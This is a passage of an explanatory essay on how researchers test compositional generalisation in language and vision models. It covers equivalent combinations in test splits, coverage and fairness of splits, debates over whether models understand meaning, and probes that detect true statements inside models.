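Models like CLIP don't necessarily have this weakness. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. When the training scenes covered enough of the possible objects, the models became nearly perfect on objects with combinations of properties they had never seen.

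### Models whose training data is closed

Such searches are almost never possible for the leading commercial models because their makers don't publish the training data, so researchers often search a public corpus instead. Ruzzetti and colleagues note that fully open models are becoming less common, and that indexing a large corpus takes a lot of time and storage even when it is public.

Such a stand-in can be good evidence of which combinations are more common. Qu and Xie tested a version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, built on OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is secret. They used PMI values from LAION-400M, which that CLIP was not trained on. On two sets of questions, accuracy rose with PMI almost exactly as it did in a version of LLaVA built on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, with gaps of 10 and 13 points between the lowest and highest PMI. Apparently,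 similar things tend to appear together in different large web datasets. However, LAION-400M may be an unusually good stand-in because its creators meant it to imitate OpenAI's data.

Absence is much harder to establish this way. If a search of a public corpus finds no matches for a combination, one can be 95% confident that a corpus of the same size from the same sources would contain fewer than three on average. The version of Dolma used for the first OLMo models has about 3 trillion tokens, while Spiesberger and colleagues cite 30 trillion for some versions of Meta's Llama 4. Finding no matches in the smaller corpus is therefore compatible with almost 30 in a corpus ten times its size, even if the search misses nothing.

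Closed corpora also come from different sources, which may include licensed books, purchased data and large amounts of model-written text. Spiesberger and colleagues expect them to contain more reworded duplicates than Olmo 3's data, because developers now often produce rewordings on purpose. Finding a combination in a public corpus is therefore good evidence that a commercial model was trained on it, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't.

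Researchers can still learn something from a model whose training history is secret if they add the new data themselves. In their experiment at realistic rates, Spiesberger and colleagues did this with two of the three models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained one copy of each with reworded test items and another without, so whatever the models had seen before affected both copies. The difference between the copies shows the effect of the added items, but not how much of the original score came from items already in the data.

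## Combinations that are new in wording but not in effect

Suppose a researcher searches a training corpus and finds no program that removes duplicates from a list and then sorts it. The corpus may still contain many programs that sort first and then remove duplicates, which gives the same result for every list. A model that treats the two tasks as the same can pass the test without combining anything in a new way.

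Combinations are equivalent if they are written differently but produce the same output for the same input. They break the assumption that no other route leads to the right answer, and searching the training data for the exact combination won't find them. In Shintani's sums, for example, a + b and b + a have the same total.

### Six orders with only two results

Take three functions that work on a string of letters. One keeps only the vowels, one keeps only the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first if there is a tie), and one sorts the letters alphabetically. Here are two orders applied to two strings:

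| Order | "banana" | "bbbbaa" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep vowels, take most frequent letter, sort | aaa → a → a | aa → a → a |
| Take most frequent letter, keep vowels, sort | a → a → a | b → nothing → nothing |

The two orders agree on "banana", whose most frequent letter is a vowel, and disagree on "bbbbaa", whose most frequent letter isn't.

The position of the sorting step doesn't affect the output, because a single letter is already in order and sorting a longer string doesn't change which letter is the most frequent. Three of the six possible orders therefore return the most frequent vowel, and the other three return the most frequent letter if it is a vowel and nothing if it isn't. Whichever order a researcher holds out, two of the five training orders always give the same output, so the model could score 100% without learning what sorting does.

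### A test with the equivalents taken out

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measured how much such equivalents matter. They trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters, then tested them on sequences missing from the training set. They used two sets of six functions.

The first set consists of ordinary string operations: the three above, plus shifting every letter one place along the alphabet, joining two strings, and joining two strings while dropping repeated letters. Many different sequences of these operations have the same overall effect. The second set consists of random one-to-one mappings, each of which swaps every letter for a different one according to a fixed table, as a simple substitution cipher does. Two sequences of these mappings hardly ever have the same overall effect,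 and Pruthi and colleagues found no duplicates when they compared every pair on 1,000 strings.

The experiment used two kinds of model. An answer-only model was trained on the names of the functions, the input and the final output. A step-by-step model was also trained on the output of each function, and had to write out these intermediate strings in the test. Both kinds were trained on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested on the other 20%.

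With random mappings, the answer-only models got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six functions, although they scored at least 90% on the training sequences with new input strings. In settings with equivalents, they scored between 70% and 100%. The step-by-step models were close to perfect throughout this part of the experiment.

Adding a seventh function that does nothing raised the score from 0% to nearly perfect. Seven functions can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but moving the idle function doesn't change the output, so the orders fall into 720 groups of seven equivalent orders. In a random 80/20 split, the training set contains on average 4.8 of the six equivalents of a held-out order, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 16,000.

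An idle function is easy to overlook because it looks like harmless padding. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, used one to fit sequences of fewer than five functions into the same format as longer ones. Their answer-only models had some success with random mappings. Pruthi and colleagues think this was probably due to the padding and to scores that included training sequences.

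The answer-only model's score of zero shows that training on whole sequences didn't teach it functions it could reuse in new combinations, but such a model might still be able to combine functions it had learned separately. A step-by-step model sees the input and output of every function. An answer-only model trained on sequences of six functions never sees what any one of them does by itself, so we can't tell whether it knew the individual functions.

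### How similar two combinations can be

With the string operations, many equivalents are only partial, like the two orders that agree on "banana". To measure them, Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings and counted how often the outputs matched. They linked two sequences if they matched on at least 1% of the strings, and put all sequences joined by a chain of links into one class. The 720 sequences of six functions formed 14 classes. The degree of shared equivalence is then

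shared equivalence = test sequences with a member of their class in training ÷ all test sequences.

In a split with 0% shared equivalence, each class appeared entirely in either training or testing. Swapping about half the members of a test class with members of a training class raised the percentage and kept the test set the same size.

A threshold of 1% may seem absurdly strict. They also tried higher ones, with these results for answer-only models:

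| Two sequences count as equivalent if they match on at least | Accuracy with 0% shared | Accuracy with 100% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The model scores 84% with the 95% threshold but 4% with the strictest one. A designer who used the 95% threshold would report that no test sequence had an equivalent in training, so the 84% would look like excellent generalisation. Most of the difference between the two scores must come from sequences that agree on some strings and not on others.

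Partial agreement can be common, as the three-function example shows. The strings in this experiment start with six different letters, so all six tie for most frequent and the tie goes to the alphabetically first. The two results then agree on about 58% of strings, including those with no vowels, for which both return nothing. A threshold of 50% would put all six orders in one class, while a threshold of 75% would separate them, even though a model could still copy many answers from one order to another.

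The strict threshold also has a drawback, because withholding a whole class can mean withholding a particular ending. In one of the classes that Pruthi and colleagues describe, most sequences end with a letter-by-letter mapping, and in another they end with the two joining functions. This may explain some of the fall to 4%. The random mappings don't have this problem because the split there was random, and the score was still zero.

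To use an equivalent, the model has to treat a sequence it has never seen as interchangeable with ones it has, much as Pereira's word-class model treated "green" as interchangeable with similar words. That is a kind of generalisation rather than looking up a stored answer, and it takes several examples. With random mappings and an idle function, a model needed four or five members of a group in training before it handled the rest. But the test is supposed to measure a different ability, which is working out an overall effect that no training sequence had.

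Equivalent combinations can also mislead anyone who marks only a step-by-step model's final answers. With the string operations, these models sometimes took a shortcut, giving the right final answer after writing wrong intermediate strings. With random mappings, final answers and complete workings had exactly the same score.

### The same effect in real programs

Pruthi and colleagues saw the pattern in larger models too, including Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. They then tried Meta's Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, on more realistic material from LiveCodeBench, a test built from problems on programming websites. It includes programs written by different people for the same problem. The model reads a program and an input and has to predict the output.

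The experiment used nine problems, each with six programs, and three copies of the model trained on equal amounts of data. The first copy's data contained no programs for the nine problems. The second copy's data included four of the six programs for five of the problems, and the third copy's included four of the six for all nine.

Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when their equivalents were in the training data, but only slightly when they weren't. Replacing the function names with random strings made no real difference, so the model wasn't just connecting a name like "distanceTraveled" with certain outputs. Accuracy also improved on a few problems without any equivalents, perhaps because similar functions were in the training data under other names.

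Programs for the same problem often use different methods and libraries, and the researchers couldn't control the programs' length, order or coverage as they had with the artificial functions, so they don't claim that equivalence was the only cause of this result. Nine problems is also a small number, and four solutions to a problem are close to reworded copies of the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues had already shown that such copies can raise scores.

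### Parts in unfamiliar positions

A split can also withhold more than its designer intended. If sorting never comes first in any training sequence, a test sequence that starts with sorting contains both a new combination and a function in a new position. A model may fail because of the new position even if it handles new combinations well.

One COGS test, for example, moves phrases like "the cake on the plate" from object to subject. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a parser that, in a single run, scored 100% on all 18 cases that put a known word into a known pattern, and 0% on the sentences with these phrases as subjects. The parser can evidently combine parts, but it had never had to attach such a phrase on the left of a verb.

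Pruthi and colleagues measure this kind of gap by comparing how often each function occupies each position. For one position, let p be a function's share of the training sequences and q its share of the test sequences. The divergence at that position is

Σ q × log(q ÷ p), summed over all functions,

and the position-wise divergence is the average over all positions. It is 0 if every function is equally common in each position in training and testing. Suppose two functions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training but 0.5 each in the test. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.51. If the training and test shares changed places, it would be only 0.37, because the measure gives most weight to functions that are common in the test but rare in training. If a function appears in a position only in the test, the divergence is infinite.

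To vary the divergence between training and test, Pruthi and colleagues made about half of the functions more likely to appear in a given position in training and the other half more likely to appear there in the test. At the strongest setting, the sampling weights differed by a factor of 220. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose, for both kinds of model and both sets of functions. It fell faster with the string operations, and they attribute this to shortcuts based on equivalents.

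Skewed sampling also reduced the number of different training sequences, from 360 to 50 at the strongest setting, which could lower accuracy by itself. For the string operations, a control with equally few sequences but no skew accounted for part of the drop in accuracy, but a significant part remained. For the random mappings, the skew explained nearly all of the drop.

They defined a similar measure for pairs of neighbouring functions. With random mappings, models performed well even when the distribution of pairs was skewed, until some pairs were missing from training entirely. Coverage also limits how much equivalents help. Some answer-only models stopped improving once about half of the test sequences had equivalents in training, and most of their remaining errors were on sequences that began with the idle function.

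Step-by-step models, which looked almost perfect earlier, also did well only near the number of functions they had trained on. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the training data covered. Functions that do nothing fill the unused positions, so changing the number of functions changes what appears in each position.

### How much coverage is fair

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a limit on how much a test may withhold from training, before most of these experiments were run. They imagined a learner that keeps a table for every function and can chain the tables together, but can't guess a missing entry. They called a training set fair if this learner would get everything right. If the set isn't fair, a model might fail only because it lacks data that any model would need.

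One example uses sentences like "if true, then not false". The first half is "true" or "false", and the second half is "true" or "false" preceded by either "not" or a word that changes nothing, which makes eight possible sentences. Four well-chosen ones are enough for training. To evaluate "if true, then not true", the learner looks up "not true" in its table and finds "false". It then looks up "if true, then false" and again finds "false". Both entries appeared in training, but in different sentences.

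By this standard, the COGS test with "the cake on the plate" is unfair, because the training data never uses such a phrase as a subject. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply that the standard is too strict to require. People can understand a long sentence even if they have never seen a subject with exactly that structure, so it is reasonable to expect the same of models.

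They support this with an experiment on the same gap. They never used a phrase like "a cat on a mat" as a subject in training, but added other kinds of noun phrase that could be both subjects and objects. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training sentences | Accuracy on "a cat on a mat" as a subject |
|---|---|
| COGS in a revised notation, enlarged by 60% with the same kinds of sentence | 1.7% |
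| Plus phrases like "a dog eating a bone" | 16.8% |
| Plus adjectives and relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plus plurals | 69.3% |
| Plus other verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Plus two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The larger training set without new kinds of phrase did no better than the original, which scored 2.1%. Adding verb tenses doesn't make noun phrases more varied, and the small gain from it is within the variation between runs. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" raised accuracy to only 6.2% when they appeared just as subjects, the position used in the test. They helped more when they also appeared as objects, presumably because the model could then learn that whatever can be an object can also be a subject.

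Training data therefore doesn't have to include the tested part in the tested position, if enough similar parts appear both there and in the positions where the tested part was seen. In Moisio and colleagues' experiments with SCAN, adding variety raised accuracy, but it also raised Keysers and colleagues' measure of divergence between combinations, which they had linked to lower accuracy. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because the divergence of the individual parts rose as well, and the CFQ splits had kept that low. Still, a high divergence between combinations doesn't necessarily make a test hard.

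### Variety and amount in images

Experiments with pictures also suggest that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image models from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as the colour and shape of an object. If each property has n values, the possible combinations form an n × n grid. Each value appeared in k combinations during training, and the models were tested on the rest. The grid of capitals and spellings at the start of this subject has n = 3 and k = 2.

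With those same numbers, the models were almost perfect on combinations from training but much worse on new ones. On coloured digits, for example, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78%. Accuracy on new combinations improved when the researchers increased either n or k. It exceeded 90% on most of the datasets when training included at least three quarters of the combinations. These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test itself.

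With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations. However, that experiment used k = 1, so it is a weak test of whether models can combine properties. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, a model can name both properties by looking only at the colour, and more pictures of red squares can't teach it to distinguish colour from shape. The result is good evidence that more data doesn't fix bad coverage, but weaker evidence about how much data helps when coverage is adequate.

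The experiments also show what a model may gain from variety. Inside a network, a picture is represented by a long list of numbers. As the training combinations became more varied, this list came closer to a simple sum of one list for the colour and another for the shape. If the sum is exact, the model can work out a missing combination from three others:

blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle

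Uselis and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, two combinations per value are then enough to recognise all the others. They also found that the representations of pretrained models, including CLIP, only partly had this structure. The models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

### What theory can guarantee

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that guarantee a model will generalise to new combinations. Its example is a picture of two small shapes, one of which may partly hide the other. Every version of each shape has to appear in training, with enough different partners that every part of it is visible at some point. If the model also has the correct rule for overlaying the shapes built in, and fits the training pictures perfectly, it will get all new combinations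 right.

In their experiments, a model with the rule built in did almost as well on the full range of combinations as on familiar ones, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect). An ordinary network fitted familiar combinations equally well but scored −0.50 on the full range, which is worse than always guessing the average picture. When the researchers left out some positions of one shape, the model with the rule failed at exactly those positions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since another model broke one of them and still succeeded. They are also hard to apply to language, where nobody can build the rule for combining the parts into the model.

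In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) study how far a model can get by substitution alone. If two fragments of input always led to the same output in training when the rest of the input was the same, a model can swap one for the other in a new input. An input is covered if the model can reach it from a training example through such swaps. In a two-step task built from random tables with 50 symbols, models' accuracy on uncovered inputs stayed at chance, about 2%. They learned covered inputs faster when more shared contexts supported the swap.

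The theory also predicts that the number of examples a substituting learner needs grows roughly as nᶜ, where n is the number of symbols and c is between 2.25 and 2.5 when the learner needs at least two shared contexts. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as many examples. The exponent stayed about the same as models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It doesn't apply to the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, which tested new sequences of functions rather than new inputs to one fixed task.

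### What a designer should report

Test combinations that have an equivalent in training make a test too easy, because the model may score well just by recognising familiar results. To rule this out, a designer should report what percentage of test combinations have an equivalent in training, how many inputs were used to compare them, and how the score changes with the threshold for counting two combinations as equivalent. Separate scores for combinations with and without equivalents would be more useful than one average. In an artificial test, random mappings make a good control. If the model shows its working, the designer should mark the intermediate steps too.

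Poor coverage makes a test unfair, because the model may score low on a part it never had a chance to learn in the role being tested. A designer should report how often each part appears in each position, and next to each other part, in both training and test data. The position-wise divergence summarises this, but cases with no training examples need a separate list, since an average can hide them. Reporting the number of different combinations in the training data, not just the number of examples, also helps. The best check is to add training examples that fill a gap in coverage while keeping the tested combinations out of training. If the score then recovers, poor coverage caused at least part of the failure.

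The designer has to report both whether equivalent combinations appear across the split and how well the training set covers each position, because fixing one problem can cause the other. A random split usually covers every position well but leaves equivalents in both the training and test sets. Moving whole classes of equivalents into the test set prevents this overlap, but may also take away every training example that ends with a particular function.

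## What success shows about understanding

Suppose a model answers correctly on a combination that a thorough search can't find in its training data, that has no equivalents there, and whose parts the data covers well. People draw three different conclusions from such a success, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. The model didn't copy its output.
2. The model applied a rule that it can use again on other inputs.
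3. The model grasps what the words mean.

A model can produce a new output without using a general rule. In McCoy and colleagues' cipher test, GPT-4 decoded most sentences with a shift of three, even though hardly any of those encoded sentences could have been in its training data. But it almost always failed with a shift of two, so it had no reliable method that worked for all shifts.

A system can also follow a general rule without understanding what its inputs mean. A one-line program that reverses letters turns "Paris" into "siraP" and works on any other name, but it contains no information about what Paris is.

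Evidence about the training data can establish that an output is new. To show that a model has a reusable rule, researchers need it to succeed on many unfamiliar combinations that it couldn't get right using only statistics over classes of words, which were enough for Pereira's model. Whether any test of this kind can show that a model grasps meaning depends on what meaning is, and there is no agreement about that.

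### What "stochastic parrot" denies

The best-known sceptical phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". This description makes two claims, one about how the model produces text and one about what the text lacks. People have since used the phrase to make several other claims, and tests with unfamiliar combinations are relevant to only some of these claims.

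| Claim | Can these tests count against it? |
|---|---|
| Models only reproduce stretches of their training text | Yes. One output that is certainly new is enough. |
| Their competence is a surface pattern that breaks when the input changes | Yes, but only through reliable success across many kinds of change. |
| They lack the internal process that reasoning requires | Partly. Success rules out a lookup table, but many other processes could give the same answers. |
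| Their words have no connection with things in the world | Not directly. |
| They can't answer for what they say, as people in a conversation can | No. This is about social standing. |
| They aren't conscious | No. |

Someone who gives up the first claim can therefore still use "stochastic parrot" to mean one of the others. Yu and colleagues concluded from Skill-Mix that GPT-4 goes beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour, but their evidence was only about reproduction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since distinguished language models from the larger AI systems built around them, which she doesn't count as stochastic parrots.

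Mathematical results from 2026 refute the claim that models only reproduce training text. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in a post that month called "VP ≠ VNP", ranked it as the year's most important result in his field so far. Nobody had a proof before, so the models couldn't have copied one from their training data. Both proofs also have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so the models must have put together long chains of valid inferences. But the results don't show which abilities generalise under which conditions, because nobody ran a controlled experiment that varied how familiar the ingredients were or compared the problem with an equally hard one in a more familiar form. The same models might still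 fail to recall in Korean a fact that they can state in German.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much data it gets. By "form" they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, so a text corpus is entirely form, whatever languages and styles it contains. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e, but a corpus contains only the e's.

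Their main illustration is a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. Then the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it sends the reply that messages about mangos and nails used to get, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

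The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment would pass some of the tests in this field. They accept that it could produce new sentences and treat words that occur in similar contexts as interchangeable. Evidence that a model produces new output or has learned word classes therefore doesn't count against their argument.

But Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will eventually fail. People keep saying new things, so to keep up without grasping meaning, it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that memorising pairs is the only alternative to grasping meaning, but the octopus could also learn a reusable rule, which is finite and covers an unlimited number of cases. Reliable success on new combinations counts against the prediction, which has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the islander's plea about the bear, it produced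 "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can offer sensible advice. Their success doesn't refute the other half of the argument, that nothing in a corpus of text connects the word "bear" with bears.

Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. By their argument, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, would lack the information it needs to work out what a program does. They concede that some of that code consists of tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests could learn from them. On their definition, predicting the output of an unfamiliar program is a direct test of whether a model grasps the program's meaning. A coding agent that runs its Whitespace programs and sees the results has access to more than form.

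Bender and Koller make similar allowances for models that learn from photographs or from signs that a conversation has succeeded, to the extent that such data reflects what speakers intend. Many current models train on images and on people's reactions to their answers, so the argument applies without qualification only to a model trained on text alone.

### Word statistics as a rival explanation

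Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, looks for the best explanation of behaviour that seems meaningful. On this account, a system understands only if it behaves as it does because of what its internal states mean. It isn't enough for those states to carry information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't do anything because of what they indicate.

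Word2Vec, an older type of language model, shows the difference. It learns to predict nearby words and in the process gives every word a list of numbers. To complete "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to ...", researchers solve

Switzerland − Swiss = Cambodia − x

and look for the word whose numbers are closest to x. One version of the model got 55% of analogies about meaning right, and 59% of those about grammar. Its numbers clearly carry information about countries and nationalities. Titus argues that the positions of words in text are enough to explain this. People use words meaningfully, so statistics about where words occur mirror what they mean, and a system that responds only to the statistics will look as if it responds to meaning. If both explanations fit, the one that assumes less is preferable.

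Reproducing human mistakes doesn't show understanding either. In one experiment, people who read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, tended to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found in 2017 that three models like Word2Vec favour the same wrong answer. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's simply tend to occur near the word "feminist".

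Titus deliberately leaves aside tests of compositional generalisation, but these tests expose an ambiguity in the argument. If "statistics" means which words tend to occur near which, held-out combinations are a good way to test the statistical explanation, because the words that occur near "Paris" don't favour "siraP" as the answer when a model is asked to reverse the word. If "statistics" means anything a network can extract from text by learning to predict it, no answer could count against the explanation, because a general rule for reversing letters would also be statistics in this sense. The explanation would then describe where the rule came from, rather than compete with it.

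Titus takes seriously the possibility that a model becomes sensitive to meaning because that helps it predict text. To test this, a researcher would propose a set of meaningful variables, look for matching structures inside the network, change those structures, and check whether the output changes as expected. The proposal would also have to explain the network better than one based on word statistics. Titus doesn't think an existing analysis of BERT, a 2018 language model, settles the matter, because the researchers who did it had given their copy extra training on sentences labelled for the structure they were looking for.

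### Recombination as understanding

One reply to the sceptics is that understanding consists in reliable recombination. A more modest version treats reliable recombination as good evidence of understanding, which other evidence could outweigh. The two views differ on a model that passes every test by some bizarre method. On the stronger view the model still understands, while on the modest one somebody should examine its internal workings before deciding.

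The strong version is most plausible for one part of meaning, the relations between expressions. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates these relations, such as that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, from the relation between words and things. Someone who draws the right conclusions from any new sentence about cars and vehicles understands how the two words are related, and it is hard to say what else there would be to understand about that relation. Søgaard argues that anyone who denies that language models understand such relations must hold that the models memorised all their inferences, even though they succeed on unseen data and are too small to store most of their training data.

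A model without enough memory to copy its whole corpus has to compress it, but that doesn't show that the model found the right rule. Grouping words into classes, as Pereira did with sixteen classes, is also compression.

Søgaard uses translation to argue that language models can learn how words relate to things. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from models of two languages, without giving them any translated examples, by lining up the patterns that words form in each model. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how expressions relate to one another. Bender and Koller had considered a similar case, and wrote that highly accurate translation by models trained on separate texts would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. The same result can therefore be taken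 as evidence of understanding or as evidence that the task doesn't require it. It does show that words form similar patterns in different languages, as one would expect if the languages reflect the same world. But two maps can match even if their readers don't know which country they show, and Søgaard calls this only "weak" reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world.

Titus also reasons from behaviour to its best explanation, so the disagreement with the modest version is mostly about how much weight to give behaviour. We readily credit other people and animals with understanding, partly because they are built like us and share our evolutionary history. Language models lack these similarities, so a test that reveals understanding in a child may reveal something else in a model.

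### Do the tests measure one ability?

The phrase "reliable recombination" suggests a single ability that models have to varying degrees. If it exists, different tests of compositional generalisation should rank models in roughly the same order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, by Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes, checked this with six kinds of model: three small networks trained from scratch, two pretrained models (Google's T5 and Meta's BART), and a parser designed for compositional generalisation. The researchers ran all six on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS were generated from rules, while people wrote GeoQuery (geography questions) and Spider (database questions).

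For any two splits, they measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1.

| Splits compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| The same split, with different random starting points | 0.76 |
| Two splits of datasets written by people | 0.54 |
| The same dataset, split in different ways | 0.38 |
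| Different datasets, split in the same way | 0.32 |
| Two splits of rule-generated datasets | 0.22 |
| One of each kind | 0.19 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |

Six models form 15 pairs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.22 means that two splits rank about nine of these pairs in the same order, compared with seven or eight by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. Even tests that all withheld long examples agreed very little across datasets, with an average τ of 0.16.

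T5 and BART scored similarly on COGS's held-out combinations, at 83% and 79%, but very differently on SCAN's "jump" test, where T5 scored 95% and BART 0.4%. Someone who had run only COGS would have judged the two models about equally good at recombining familiar parts.

Rankings of only six models are coarse, and on the "jump" test five of the six scored between 0% and 0.4%, so their order there means almost nothing. But the researchers found no relation between how hard two splits were and how closely their rankings agreed, and random variation between runs would lower τ only from 1 to about 0.75. The rest of the disagreement must come from differences between the tests. Many of the highest agreements were between a random split and a compositional one, which suggests that the tests agree partly because they all measure ordinary skill at the task.

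Replacing words with invented ones also changed the order. Agreement between an original split and its reworded version ranged from 0.23 to 0.69. A pass on one of these tests is therefore evidence about that kind of combination in that kind of data, and a claim about recombination in general needs further evidence.

### When the notation decides the score

COGS tests whether a model can give the meaning of a sentence, but a program can only mark the string of symbols used to represent that meaning. *ReCOGS*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts, shows how much scores can depend on the choice of symbols. COGS writes each variable as an x, an underscore and a number, although the number alone identifies the variable. When the researchers deleted the x and the underscore, a Transformer's score rose from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in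 training only by itself.

The likely cause is that the network memorised how often an x follows a comma in the answers. In the training set, a comma comes before an x 44,846 times but before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. This biases the network towards writing an x after a comma, even when it should write a name.

The numbers caused a bigger problem because they give word positions, so a deeply nested sentence requires numbers that never occurred in training. The researchers joined training examples into longer ones without adding any deeper nesting. With enough of these, both types of network did far better on deep nesting than any published result. Length and unfamiliar numbers had hidden the networks' ability to handle nesting.

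Phrases like "the cake on the table" raise a similar difficulty. In training they appear only as objects, late in the sentence, so their variables always have fairly high numbers, but when they are subjects they need low ones. The table shows accuracy on sentences with such subjects after various changes to the training set, none of which adds the tested combination.

| Training set | LSTM | Transformer |
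|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 8% | 19% |
| The same, plus an occasional "um" to shift the numbers | 9% | 21% |
| Phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" as subjects and objects | 55% | 25% |
| The same phrases, with the label that COGS uses for "on the table" | 89% | 83% |

The last two rows differ only in a label in the answers. The sentence and its meaning stay the same, yet the Transformer's score more than triples. Reusing the label does give the network a hint, because the network sees that label attached to subjects. But a score that depends this much on a label can't cleanly measure whether a network works out meanings.

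Notation can also make a test too easy. Models score much higher on another version of COGS that drops variables altogether. But that version represents "A zebra needs to walk" in a way that would equally fit one zebra needing a different zebra to walk, so models don't have to track which zebra is which. The revised dataset keeps the variables, gives them random numbers, and accepts any consistent renaming, so table(46) AND sturdy(46) and table(1) AND sturdy(1) count as the same answer. The networks did worse with random numbers than with numbers that followed the word order, because they had been relying on the order of the numbers, which has nothing to do with meaning.

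### Looking for the same fact inside the model

When the wording of an answer might distort its score, researchers can examine the model's internal states instead of the answer. While a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word. Researchers train a small detector, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers. They then test the probe on negated, reworded or translated statements. If it still works, it has found something more general than a feature of the original sentences.

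In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained detectors for a Meta model with 33 billion parameters, using plain statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested the detectors on scientific facts, then on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

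| Layer, out of 60 | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The detectors had generalised to a new subject but did worse than guessing on statements containing "not". For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. They concluded that the detectors had learned some feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere. The second column seems to support this, but the last is weaker evidence because negations made up only about 3% of the enlarged training set, so a detector could ignore them and still do well in training.

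One candidate for the misleading feature is whether the words in a statement belong together:

| Statement | True? | Do the words belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is in Libya | Yes | Yes |
| Rome is in Libya | No | No |
| Tripoli isn't in Libya | No | Yes |
| Rome isn't in Libya | Yes | No |

In the first two rows the columns match, so a detector trained on plain statements can't distinguish truth from association. In the last two rows they have opposite values, so a detector that relied on association would get every negated statement wrong.

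In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) set out to fix the failure and found that separating true statements from false ones takes two directions in the space of internal states, not one. In a comment on *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs*, one of the three explains that negated statements separate along a different direction from plain ones, so a detector trained only on plain statements shouldn't be expected to transfer to negated ones. A detector built on both directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, and *Truth is Universal* reports the same structure in models from Google and Meta.

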